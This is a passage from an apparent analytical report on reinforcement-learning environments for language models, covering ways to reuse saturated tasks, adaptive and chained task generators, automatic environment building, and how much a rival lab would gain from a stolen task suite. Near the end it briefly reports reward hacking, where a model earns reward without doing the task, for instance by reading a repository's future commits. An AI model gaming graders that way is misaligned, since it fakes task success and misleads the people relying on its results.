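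The size of the pool is better evidence that recycling can be repeated than the half-point improvement is. That improvement came entirely from the 2024 AIME, a 30-question competition exam, where accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.7%. Scores on the other four benchmarks barely changed and were slightly lower overall.

The method also could not be applied to the largest group of saturated problems, the 2,455 on which the starting model never failed, because there was no wrong rollout to cut. Recycling therefore recovered just under half of the saturated set.

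More sampling would make some of the rest useful again. A run of 128 successes is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model has roughly an even chance of getting through 128 attempts without a failure, but only an 8% chance of getting through 512. As the policy improves, though, finding a mistake takes more attempts, twice as many each time the failure rate halves.

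### Writing wrong answers on purpose

A lab can avoid the search by having the policy make mistakes deliberately. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted the policy to solve each problem as a student with one specific, plausible misconception would. They put two of these wrong solutions into each group of eight rollouts. GRPO then gives each of the six correct rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones −1.73.

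They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight of its attempts. This is a looser test of saturation than 128 attempts, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time still has a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row. The models probably still failed some of these problems in ordinary sampling, which would explain why plain GRPO improved the 4-billion-parameter model by three points.

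Yang and colleagues compared deliberate errors with changes at other stages of training. They reworded the problems or added irrelevant information to them. They sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the policy's choice of words more random. They added a score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) or from a language model acting as judge to the pass-or-fail reward. They also tried "zero padding", which adds imaginary failures with no corresponding text to the advantage calculation.

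One of their baselines was Mixed-CUTS, from *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It generates half of each group normally. In the other half, the policy starts normally, then picks each token at random from a short list of likely candidates, with equal probability. The aim is to make the policy depart from its usual output often enough to produce some failures.

The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general reasoning and instruction following.

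| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions | 27.51 | 35.62 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 27.62 | 37.61 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| Irrelevant information added | 28.05 | 39.26 |
| Problems reworded | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| Higher temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
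| Deliberately wrong rollouts | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Judge's score for reasoning quality | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Judge's score for diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Zero padding, three imaginary failures | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Only deliberate errors and the reward model beat plain GRPO on both models. Several other methods helped one model and hurt the other, so a lab would have to test them on its own policy before adopting them.

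When zero padding added eight imaginary failures to each group, the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 32.36, worse than before training. Imaginary failures contain no actual wrong answers for the policy to move away from, so every correct answer is reinforced equally and the policy ends up imitating itself.

Recycling works only if the wrong rollout contains an actual mistake, and using failures without one can be worse than using none. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the final answer in correct solutions. Training then penalised sound reasoning, and the averages fell to 27.70 and 33.38. The smaller model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped to 2.5%, compared with 17.1% under plain GRPO.

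The gains from deliberate errors varied by model. For the smaller model, Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with three random seeds, and the average rose from 29.38 to 32.04, a gap several times the variation between runs. The 4-billion-parameter result is harder to interpret, because deliberate errors did no better than plain GRPO across the four mathematics benchmarks. The advantage came from the other four, above all GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Plain GRPO had lowered the model's GPQA score from 38.9% to 31.3%, while the model trained with deliberate errors scored 40.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the damage caused by ordinary training on saturated problems. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from a different family, the average rose only from 24.97 to 25.63, and instruction following got worse.

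How well Mixed-CUTS works depends heavily on the training data. Liang and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME when trained with Mixed-CUTS, compared with 26.6% under GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tested the same method, it scored 10.7% on that exam, compared with 27.4% for GRPO. Liang and colleagues had trained on the full MATH set, which still included many problems that the model sometimes failed. Their method may have helped mainly by improving exploration on those problems.

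### Mixing recycled and fresh tasks

A working lab would train on both recycled and fresh tasks, and the evidence on mixing them looks contradictory. Kim and colleagues got 44.5% from failure prefixes alone but only 42.3% after adding the unsaturated MATH problems. Yang and colleagues found that deliberate errors helped at every mixture they tried. Even when only 40% of the problems were saturated, the average rose from 37.97 to 39.78.

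The two results come from different comparisons. Yang and colleagues kept the mixture fixed and compared training with and without recycling. The nearest comparison in the other experiment is between unsaturated problems alone, at 41.7%, and the same problems plus failure prefixes, at 42.3%, so recycling helped slightly there too. The drop from 44.5% to 42.3% means that the added fresh problems were less useful than the recycled ones they were mixed with. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of the fresh problems soon became saturated during training.

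A lab could recycle each task as it saturates. Yang and colleagues tried this on a small scale, checking every ten steps for problems the policy now solved in all eight attempts. By step 80 they had added 443 problems to the recycled pool, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. They report no comparison run without these problems, so ordinary training may account for some of the rise.

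### Ranking answers that are all correct

If the policy never fails a task, a lab can still rank its correct answers by quality. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on questions it had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They ranked the answers either by having a model compare them in pairs or by favouring those in which the policy had been most certain of each word.

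Training the model to prefer its most certain answers raised its accuracy on long sums from 10.6% to 29.3%, while plain imitation of correct answers reached 19.4%. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the result depended on which model judged the answers. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5%, but when the model judged its own answers, one training method lowered accuracy to 55.4%.

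The gains almost disappeared on a version of the model that had already had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond helpfully to requests. Its accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.4% with the large judge, and fell to 82.1% when training favoured certainty. The base model may have been learning tidy habits that instruction tuning already teaches. Since a lab's working policy has usually had that training, the base-model results probably overstate what the lab could gain.

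Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, report a larger effect on a stronger model. They trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary grading when a group of eight rollouts had mixed results. When all eight had the same result, a judge model compared them in pairs and the resulting ranking set the rewards. The trained model averaged 53.9% over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, against 46.3% with ordinary grading alone. Training also needed about half as many rollouts per step, because it no longer discarded groups with uniform results.

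Not all of this gain came from saturated tasks. The judge also ranked groups in which every rollout had failed, and Zhou and colleagues don't separate the gains from the two kinds of group. Their main judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, has 685 billion parameters, about 85 times as many as the policy. Some of the improvement must come from information about good reasoning that is in the judge but not in the old tasks or their graders.

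### Making hundreds of attempts

A simpler approach is to keep the tasks and the grader as they are and sample far more rollouts per task. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) increased the group from 16 rollouts to 512. At a pass rate of 0.999, this raises the chance that a group has both passes and failures from under 2% to 40%.

The experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, the heavily trained model that later gained only half a point from another 3,600 chip-hours on its old problems. After 174 hours on 64 H100 chips, its score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 in mathematics, from 52.0 to 54.2 in programming and from 61.3 to 63.1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. A control run with 16 rollouts lasted 134 hours and gained 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 points. The training method therefore caused part of the plateau.

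The run got past the plateau, but it used about 11,000 chip-hours to gain between 1.3 and 2.2 points. Zeng and colleagues gained 3.4 points with the same starting model and a tenth of the chip-hours by training it on new environments. The benchmarks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in compute is large.

With the extra attempts, the share of rollouts that came from mixed groups rose from 41% to 62%, but more than a third still came from groups in which all 512 attempts had the same outcome. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those tasks the model always solved and how many it always failed. Large groups also use more rollouts for each mixed group. At the 41% rate, 512 rollouts split into 32 groups of 16 would give about 13 mixed groups, while a single group of 512 can give at most one.

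Liu and colleagues explain the benefit differently. An update changes the probability of every possible token, including correct ones that the policy didn't happen to sample, and some of those can lose ground. In their simplified model, a token with probability $p$ that goes unsampled in $N$ draws contributes an expected

$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

to this side effect, which shrinks as $N$ grows. More attempts therefore make each update more reliable, whether or not the task is saturated. The larger groups also ran more efficiently on their hardware, which generated rollouts about twice as fast.

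### Long tasks and larger models

Most of this evidence concerns short mathematics problems, while much of the money in the environment market goes into tasks that take an agent many steps. In the nearest experiment on such tasks, Pu, Li and colleagues (*Explore More, Drift Less*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications in which an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns. They had only 90 training tasks, and the model attempted each task 32 times in each of 90 training steps.

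By the end, the policy's average reward on those tasks was above 0.99, and in most groups every attempt succeeded. Yet its score on separate development tasks kept rising until the last step, when it reached 87.3%. The hardest tasks kept producing groups with both successes and failures long after the easier ones had stopped. A run with groups of 8 finished 16.4 points lower on the test set, but it also made only a quarter as many attempts.

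The penalty for drifting from the starting model mattered too. Without it, the policy's behaviour became much less varied after about step 70, and the development score stalled at 81.6%. A lab that lets the policy settle into one way of doing things can therefore run out of useful failures early. Pu and colleagues showed only that a small set of long tasks can stay useful through many passes; they didn't try to revive tasks that had already saturated.

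Failure prefixes would be harder to use on tasks like these. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is only text, but an agent that goes wrong has also changed files or sent messages. To restart from the middle of an attempt, the lab must save the state of the environment or replay the agent's actions. Software containers make this feasible, but 128 attempts at a task with dozens of turns take far more compute than 128 short answers. But an agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task, so failures may stay common for longer.

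A bigger gap in the evidence is that the recycling experiments used only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be most useful to frontier labs, which have the most trouble finding unsaturated problems, but that its value for frontier models is unknown. A large model's remaining failures might be instructive mistakes like those of the smaller models, or they might come mostly from grading errors and ambiguous instructions, which recycling can't turn into good training data.

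### What recycling means for a stolen suite

These techniques are public, and Kim et al. and Yang et al. have released their code, so a rival can use the same methods as the owner. A stolen suite contains the tasks and graders those methods need.

A stolen set of tasks doesn't contain the rival's failures. Each lab has to find where its own policy goes wrong, and search again as the policy changes. The rival might also copy the owner's stored wrong rollouts, but these record a different model's mistakes. A prefix from which the owner's policy recovers half the time might leave a weaker policy almost no chance. The rival would seldom need such prefixes at first anyway, because many of the tasks that the owner has saturated would still give it groups of rollouts with both successes and failures in ordinary training.

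Recycling therefore helps the owner before it helps a rival. It restores some of the tasks' value to the owner, which narrows any advantage the rival gets from coming to the tasks fresh. The rival can recycle the same tasks later, after it has learned what it can from them in the normal way.

Methods that depend on a judge help the rival more. A lab behind the frontier can download or rent a judge stronger than its own policy, as Zhou and colleagues did. The lab with the strongest model has no better judge available, and self-judging is unreliable. When Hiss and colleagues had a model rank its own correct answers, its accuracy on long sums doubled, but one training method made it much worse at school mathematics.

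## The case that an environment outlasts its tasks

An environment may outlast its tasks, so counting saturated tasks may be the wrong way to measure how much use it has left. After a policy has solved every task in a cloned online shop, for example, the lab can still add products, invent customers and set new goals. If a program writes the tasks, the lab can have it write harder ones. On this view, a lab uses up its tasks but keeps the simulated software, task generators, graders and stored trajectories.

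The view holds only if making a new task from old parts costs much less than building one from nothing, and if the new task teaches something the old ones did not. The evidence is good for the first claim and mixed for the second.

### Raising the difficulty one level at a time

Zeng and colleagues, whose sorting environment stopped teaching when its difficulty was fixed too low, also built an adaptive version. It works like this:

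1. Training starts with only level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range and generates a list to sort. At level $d$ the list has about $3 \times 1.1^d$ numbers, which gives 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20.
3. The program counts attempts and successes at the top level of the range.
4. After at least eight groups' worth of attempts at that level, it works out the policy's accuracy. At 90% or more, the top level goes up by one. Either way, the count starts again from zero.
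5. The range holds at most four levels, so the bottom level eventually rises along with the top. When the top reaches level 10, the policy practises on levels 7 to 10.

When the range is full, the policy has already reached 90% on three of its four levels. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a task at that pass rate, but here the policy gets more practice at each level before that level leaves the range. The grader also gives partial credit by raising the share of numbers in the right place to the tenth power, so a list of 20 with two numbers swapped scores about 0.35. A group of answers can therefore still be useful for training even if none of them is perfect.

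The procedure sets no upper limit on difficulty, but the length of answer a model can write imposes one. The formula gives a list of about 350 numbers at level 50 and 41,000 at level 100.

Some of the graders should also keep working as models improve. In the integration environment, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the policy the derivative to integrate. To grade an answer, the program differentiates it and compares the result with that derivative. It never has to solve an integral, so it could grade a policy that is better at integration than any program its builders have.

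### More problems or more kinds of problem

Adaptive difficulty helps even when a fixed range includes problems of the right difficulty. Zeng and colleagues repeated their adaptive runs on 256 environments, but with levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20 instead. That fixed range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached, yet adaptive training did better with all four models.

The best-known result for adaptive environments is the 3.37-point gain by ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stalled on its original training data. But the 400 environments in that run were new to the model as well as adaptive, so the result doesn't show that an adaptive version of the old data would have improved the model further.

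Another experiment tested whether variety matters by training the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with each larger collection including the smaller ones. The researchers then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments they hadn't trained on. Every model did better with larger collections. A single environment can generate as many problems as a lab wants, so a shortage of problems can't explain the difference.

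This supports building generators, but it also limits how long each one will be useful. After a policy has learned everything from a generator that carries over to other work, it can still fail some of the new problems the generator produces. Counting mixed groups would not reveal this, because the groups would still be mixed.

*LegoEnv* (2026) describes an apparent example. Its developers trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 1,516 environments. The pass rate in evaluation rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then stopped improving, while the reward on the training environments kept rising. Even the early gain was not statistically significant.

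### Joining old environments together

A lab can get more variety from the environments it already has by combining them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 short reasoning environments. If one environment outputs a list and another takes a list as input, the paper's program can chain the two and compute the correct final answer. The policy's task can then be to work through the chain, or to find the order of steps that leads to a given result.

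Chaining can make saturated skills useful for training again. If a policy gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a chain of $k$ steps with probability

$$p^k.$$

If a policy succeeds at each step 95% of the time, a chain of 13 or 14 steps lowers its pass rate to about one half. At 99%, that takes 69 steps. As the policy improves, the chains must get much longer to keep the pass rate near one half, until they no longer fit in the model's context window.

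Xiang and colleagues compared training on chained and single environments, using the same number of problems and training steps. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | 300 single environments | 50 environments, combined | 300 environments, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
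| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | not tested | 61.1 |

Training on 50 environments combined into chains worked at least as well as training on 300 single ones, so a lab can get much more from a collection by recombining it. The smallest model's results also revealed wear that doesn't show up in mixed groups. The model earned higher rewards on single environments than on chains, but its benchmark average soon peaked at around 50.5. With chains, the average was still rising at the end of the run.

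Longer chains were not clearly better. The averages for chains of two to six steps ranged from 50.7 to 51.2, a spread that could easily be chance.

### Rewriting tasks to suit the policy

Most software tasks have no difficulty setting, so *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite them. The language model proposes a harder version of a task when the policy's pass rate rises above 80%, and an easier one when it falls below 20%. A second model first summarises where the policy went wrong, so the rewrite can target its weaknesses.

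A harder version replaces the original only if its pass rate is lower than the original's but still above 20%. An easier version replaces it only if its pass rate is higher but still below 80%. This rule rejects rewrites that make a task impossible. In a text-based household game, the rewriting model made one task harder by asking for an object that appears less often in the house.

The researchers tested rewriting by adding it to a system that already trained both the policy and the model judging its steps. Rewriting helped in every setting, but less on kinds of task that weren't used in training. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop software, it raised accuracy from 49.6% to 52.1% on familiar kinds of task and from 20.0% to 21.3% on unfamiliar ones. In the household game, the gains were 4.6 points and 1.8 points, respectively.

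The supply of tasks held up well. The number of accepted rewrites grew roughly in line with training steps, and a stronger model could solve 94% to 97% of these rewrites at least once in 16 attempts.

Graders were harder to reuse than the software. On OSWorld, the rewriting model could add or remove hints without touching the grader, but changing the goal required new files to check the result. The researchers prepared these in advance for only 47 of the 230 training tasks. For the rest, a lab that wanted a different goal would have to write another grader, even though it could reuse the desktop software.

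*EnvHarness* (2026) describes a way around this. A language model changes the conditions of a task but keeps its success check. It can block actions, alter what the policy sees, or take actions before the policy starts. For instance, it could put the software into an awkward state and then disable the easiest way out. The original check still applies because the goal hasn't changed.

A policy that rarely fails provides few failures to guide rewriting. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) instead describes making existing command-line environments harder step by step, without waiting for the policy to fail. The method raised two Qwen3.6 models' scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark by 14.4 and 18.0 points. The tasks also stayed useful for longer than ones built around the policy's weaknesses.

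### Problems with no known best answer

A task can also last longer if its grader sets no maximum score. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) trained models on open mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The policy writes a program that places the circles, and the reward is that sum.

Each attempt starts from an earlier program, which the policy tries to improve. Good programs go into a database of up to 10,000 and become starting points for later attempts, so the policy must keep improving on its own work. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to start from the same basic program every time, training produced much worse results, worse even than using the database with no training.

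With the database, the trained model's average best total over three runs was 2.35 after 200 steps, while the untrained model reached 2.10 after 600. Training on circle packing also improved the model on other open problems, so it had learned something about improving programs in general. An 8-billion-parameter model found a packing with a total of 2.63598308, beating the best published result of 2.63598283.

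That margin also shows how little room for improvement may remain. A best packing exists, though nobody has proved what it is, and the policy may already be extremely close to it. Suppose 15 programs in a group of 16 reach about 2.636 and one crashes. Under standard GRPO, all 15 get an advantage of almost exactly +0.26, even if their scores differ in later decimal places, so the policy learns to avoid crashes but learns little about packing circles.

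Other open-ended goals probably leave more room for improvement. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes building research environments with continuous scores, for goals such as making a program run faster or a material conduct better. Tasks like these could stay useful for a long time, although each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

### How one clone carries hundreds of tasks

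A clone of a shopping site consists of pages, a database and rules for what each button does. To make a task, a builder fills the database with customers and orders, writes a request such as "return the blue jacket and keep the shoes", and specifies what the database should contain at the end. The grader compares the final database with that specification. The builder can make more tasks by changing the customer, the order, the returns policy or the request, without rebuilding the site. A program can also generate longer tasks by linking actions so that the result of one is the input to the next.

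A code repository can also supply many tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a public project that began with 30,000 repositories and 450,000 proposed code changes. After filtering, it had 21,336 tasks, fewer than one per repository. Deliberately breaking working code yields far more tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) describes a method that creates hundreds of bugs in each repository and uses the existing tests as graders. Kourabi and Patel believe that labs are buying failed start-ups for their private code.

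They also report that a cloned website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Labs buy each clone once and reuse it for later models. If a clone supports 300 tasks, the software costs about $67 per task. If the lab writes 300 new tasks for each of three generations of models, that falls to about $22. Writing and checking the tasks costs extra. Labs can also combine clones, for example by sending an agent a change of plan through a chat program while it is editing code.

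Reuse doesn't prove that models still learn much from a clone. A lab might keep an old clone because it costs little to run, or to check that a new model hasn't lost a skill. Kourabi and Patel give no figures for how much later models gain. Hundreds of tasks in one clone share the same menus and forms, so practice on some makes the others easier. If the real website changes its design, models trained on an old clone may learn habits that no longer work.

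Labs also keep the trajectories and, according to Kourabi and Patel, feed them into *mid-training*, a stage in which the model keeps learning to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. A trajectory can be useful here even if its task is saturated, because the model learns by predicting the recorded steps and doesn't need a mixture of successes and failures. But a trajectory reflects the skill of the model that produced it, so once a lab's new models start out better than that model ever became, they can learn little from it.

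### The trouble with automatic building

All of this is much cheaper if AI models can build the environments. Zeng and colleagues tried leading models but found it hard to get clear instructions, valid and varied problems, and graders that could handle unexpected answers, so they built all 400 of their environments by hand.

Later work confirms the problem but shows that checks and repairs can fix much of it. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete. Some sites had broken links, and others lacked a button that the task required. Automatic checks and repairs, which took about 18 minutes per site, raised the share to 94.8%. The success rate of people trying the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

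Bad tasks also harmed training. When the researchers removed the check for impossible tasks, the trained policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. The policy had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for a large language model.

Like tasks with broken graders, the remaining 5% of impossible tasks would make up a growing share of the suite as the lab retired solved ones. They would look just like very hard tasks, so a lab that saved its unsolved tasks for a future model could end up saving mostly broken ones.

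A common safeguard is to keep a task only if its grader accepts a reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a task's instructions, data, solution, tests and software together and then applies this check. The check catches many faults, but not a mistake that the solution and the grader share. *K2-Horizon* identifies such shared mistakes as the main reason sound answers failed on tasks that no agent appeared able to solve. Its developers trust a very hard task only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

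A good grader is hard to write because it must accept every valid solution, including ones its author never considered. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on writing graders, describes a grader that rejected a harmless database query because its author had not listed the tool as permitted. For office tasks, *Cowork-Gym* (2026) warns that fixed checks can be too brittle and AI judges too lenient.

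Even so, automatic building now produces environments in large numbers. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes 97,659 scientific environments that its developers generated from code repositories and filtered automatically. Xiang and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write their 300 reasoning environments before filtering them. The objection now concerns how much checking the environments need and how many a lab must throw away, rather than whether models can build them at all. Jiaxin Zhang describes one project that discarded about half of its finished command-line tasks because a leading model couldn't solve them in 16 attempts.

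### Whether cheap tasks teach enough

Reliable environments can still be too similar or too simple. *AutoGym* (2026) warns that tasks a model writes in one go often only look hard, because convoluted wording hides a problem that a similar model can easily solve. Jiaxin Zhang reports that in one large project, average performance roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. This is compatible with the steady gains that Zeng and colleagues saw up to 256 environments. Neither result gives a lab much reason to expect its ten-thousandth generated environment to teach as much as its hundredth.

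Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make the economic version of this objection in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They argue that cheap tasks are less varied and give weaker rewards. They expect the computing for each task to cost thousands of dollars over its life, so they consider it a false economy to save a little on the task itself. They predicted that labs would move towards tasks that take experts a long time to make. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it benefits if labs agree.

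Their argument is strongest against large numbers of shallow tasks and weaker against generators like those of Zeng and colleagues, which took expert work to build but need almost no further work to produce each extra problem. Adaptive difficulty also reduces wasted computing, because fewer rollouts go to problems that are far too easy or too hard. But it can't turn practice at sorting into experience of running a business or debugging a large system. For skills like those, a lab needs realistic software and well-chosen goals, and experts may have to keep supplying the goals.

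Erdil and colleagues also assume that a lab uses each task about five times across research and production runs. This fits with tasks staying useful after one run, but it doesn't necessarily mean they stay useful for several generations of models. Many research runs restart from the same early version of a model, for which the task is as hard as it was the first time.

### Which parts last longest

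The table ranks the parts of a suite from shortest to longest expected life. The order of the last three is the least certain because no study has followed them through several generations of models.

| Part | Expected life | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate records | Part of one training run, because the policy keeps changing | **Evidence:** Bae and colleagues got better results from pass rates measured during training than from earlier ones |
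| Fixed tasks that the policy sometimes solves | Often one long run; perhaps several for long professional tasks | **Evidence** for small models; **reasoning** for the largest ones |
| Trajectories | Until new models start out better than the policy that produced them | **Reasoning**, though Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse them |
| Tasks still too hard | Until a model begins to solve them, and then as long as other fixed tasks; broken ones never become useful | **Reasoning**; *K2-Horizon* gives evidence that some are broken |
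| Graders | As long as the goal they check; general rule-checkers can last as long as their generator | **Evidence** from *RLAnything* that new goals can need new graders; **reasoning** for the rank |
| Application clones | Until the real software changes or new tasks in the clone stop teaching useful skills | **Reasoning**, supported by reports of reuse but no measured gains |
| Generators | As long as they can produce problems that are harder and teach something new | **Evidence** from Zeng and colleagues over 400 training steps on small models; **reasoning** beyond that |

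## The case that a weaker rival gains more from a stolen suite than its owner still can

After a theft, the owner and the rival both have the tasks, but only the owner's policy has already trained on them. The argument for worrying about theft starts from this difference. A task that the owner's policy now solves almost every time may be one that the rival's solves less than half the time, which is close to the ideal pass rate for training.

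### What "gains more" can mean

People who argue about stolen suites often mix up three comparisons. The easiest is between the training signal each lab would get from running the suite today, because it requires only their pass rates.

The owner's total improvement over the suite's whole life includes everything it learned before the theft, so a rival could have a much stronger signal today and still end up with the same total or a smaller one. Asking whether the rival gains more than the owner *still can* leaves out the owner's past gains, which favours the rival. On a task that the owner solves 95% of the time and the rival 40%, the owner's pass rate can rise by at most 5 points and the rival's by up to 60. But room to improve doesn't guarantee progress, because a task that the rival never solves leaves it the most room and gives it no signal.

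An owner worried about its lead should care most about how the theft changes the gap between the labs. The owner keeps its copy and its own pace, so whatever the theft adds to the rival's progress makes the owner's lead smaller by the same amount than it would have been otherwise. Suppose the owner gains six points a year on some measure of ability, and the rival would gain three without the stolen suite and four with it. The suite adds only one point a year for the rival, perhaps much less than it still adds for the owner, but the gap widens by two points a year instead of three.

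If the rival could have bought equally good tasks, however, the theft saves it money and may not change the gap between it and the owner at all. Barber and Denain heard from several interviewees that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, 50,000 tasks would cost $10 million to $100 million.

### When a task gives the weaker model more signal

Write $o$ for the owner's pass rate on a task and $r$ for the rival's, with $r$ below $o$. If reward variance measures the signal, the rival gets more of it when $r(1-r)$ is larger than $o(1-o)$. The difference between the two factorises:

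$$r(1-r) - o(1-o) = (o-r)(o+r-1).$$

The factor $o-r$ is positive because the owner's policy is better at the task. The sign therefore depends on the other factor, and the rival gets more signal exactly when

$$o + r > 1.$$

The chance of a mixed group, $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, leads to the same rule. It is symmetric around $p=1/2$ and, for any group of two or more, rises steadily as $p$ goes from 0 to one half. So the lab whose pass rate is closer to one half gets more mixed groups. Since the rival has the lower pass rate, its rate is the closer one exactly when the two rates add up to more than 1.

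Here is the rule applied to a task that the owner has nearly mastered and to one that is still hard for both labs:

| | Nearly mastered task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's pass rate | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Rival's pass rate | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Owner's reward variance | 0.048 | 0.210 |
| Rival's reward variance | 0.240 | 0.029 |
| Owner's chance of a mixed group of 16 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
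| Rival's chance of a mixed group of 16 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The rival's reward variance is five times the owner's on the nearly mastered task, but the owner's is seven times the rival's on the hard task. In a suite of only these two kinds of task, the rival would get more total signal than the owner if at least about 48% of the tasks were the nearly mastered kind.

The rule also applies to tasks that the owner no longer uses. An owner that drops tasks at a pass rate of 0.9, as Khatri and colleagues do, probably still has copies of them. A weaker rival would now gain more from each of these tasks than the owner would, as long as the rival's pass rate on it is above 0.1. If the owner dropped tasks at 0.7 instead, the rival's pass rate would have to be above 0.3.

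For a whole suite, it helps to put tasks and policies on one scale. Suppose that a policy with skill $s$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}},$$

which is how chess ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. The two pass rates then add up to 1 when the task's difficulty lies halfway between the two labs' skills. Easier tasks give the rival more signal and harder ones give the owner more. A suite of new tasks, chosen because the owner's current model often fails them, lies mostly above the halfway point. An old suite that the owner has trained on for months lies mostly below it.

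The rule holds only for measures that treat a pass rate of 0.2 the same as one of 0.8, and some algorithms don't. Zyphra's, which divides each advantage by the group's mean reward, gives extra weight to tasks with low pass rates. The expected weight on a task, counting groups without a success as zero, is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^G.$$

On a task with pass rates of 0.5 for the owner and 0.2 for the rival, the sum is 0.7, so the rule favours the owner. With Zyphra's weighting and groups of 16, however, the owner gets 0.50 and the rival 0.77. On the hard task in the table, the owner still gets more, at 0.70 against 0.36. The choice of algorithm can therefore change which lab gains more from a task, but very hard tasks remain more useful to the stronger lab.

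Grading errors also hurt the owner more than the rival. When the grader wrongly rejects one correct attempt in a hundred, these errors account for 16% of the owner's recorded failures on the nearly mastered task, but less than 1% of the rival's. The rival also has more real failures to learn from.

The rule compares how strongly a task changes each policy, but not whether the change is useful. None of these formulas measures what a policy learns from the contrast between its successes and failures. A weak policy's rare successes may be lucky guesses, while the owner's policy may succeed through sound work.

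### What the owner's records would add

A thief who reaches a lab's suite may also reach the records of how the lab's models did on each task. The owner's pass rates would immediately give a weaker lab an order of difficulty. Without them, the weaker lab would have to run 800,000 rollouts to sort 50,000 unfamiliar tasks by difficulty with 16 attempts each.

The most useful records for the rival might be old ones that the owner no longer needs. The owner's policy was once about as good as the rival's is now. The rival could attempt 500 of the tasks, find the stage of the owner's training whose results best match its own, and use the pass rates from that stage to estimate its own on the other 49,500. This would take 8,000 rollouts, 1% of the full screening.

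The records would also help with tasks that the rival always fails. Those that the owner's policy later solved must be possible, unless the policy fooled the grader. The rival could keep those tasks and ignore the ones that nobody has solved.

A rival that steals the suite without any records still gets some of the owner's labour. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by looking up the fix in a repository's future commits. One founder told them that a grader needs many rounds of checking before it can resist this. If the owner has already closed the loopholes, the rival gets the repaired suite.

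The sum rule would not apply to stored trajectories. On the hard task in the table, the rival succeeds in 3% of its attempts, and most of its groups contain no success. The owner succeeds in 30%, so after a few thousand rollouts it has many hundreds of correct solutions. The rival could use supervised fine-tuning to imitate them, which doesn't require its own policy to succeed. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier already tend to be more interested in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, because it is easier to set up. If that is typical, a theft that included trajectories might help the rival most on the tasks where it would gain least under the sum rule.

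### Whether one model's ranking suits another

The value of the records depends on whether tasks that were hard for the owner's earlier model are also hard for the rival's. They might not be, because the two labs train on different data. The rival's model could, for example, be better with databases than the owner's earlier model was but worse with spreadsheets.

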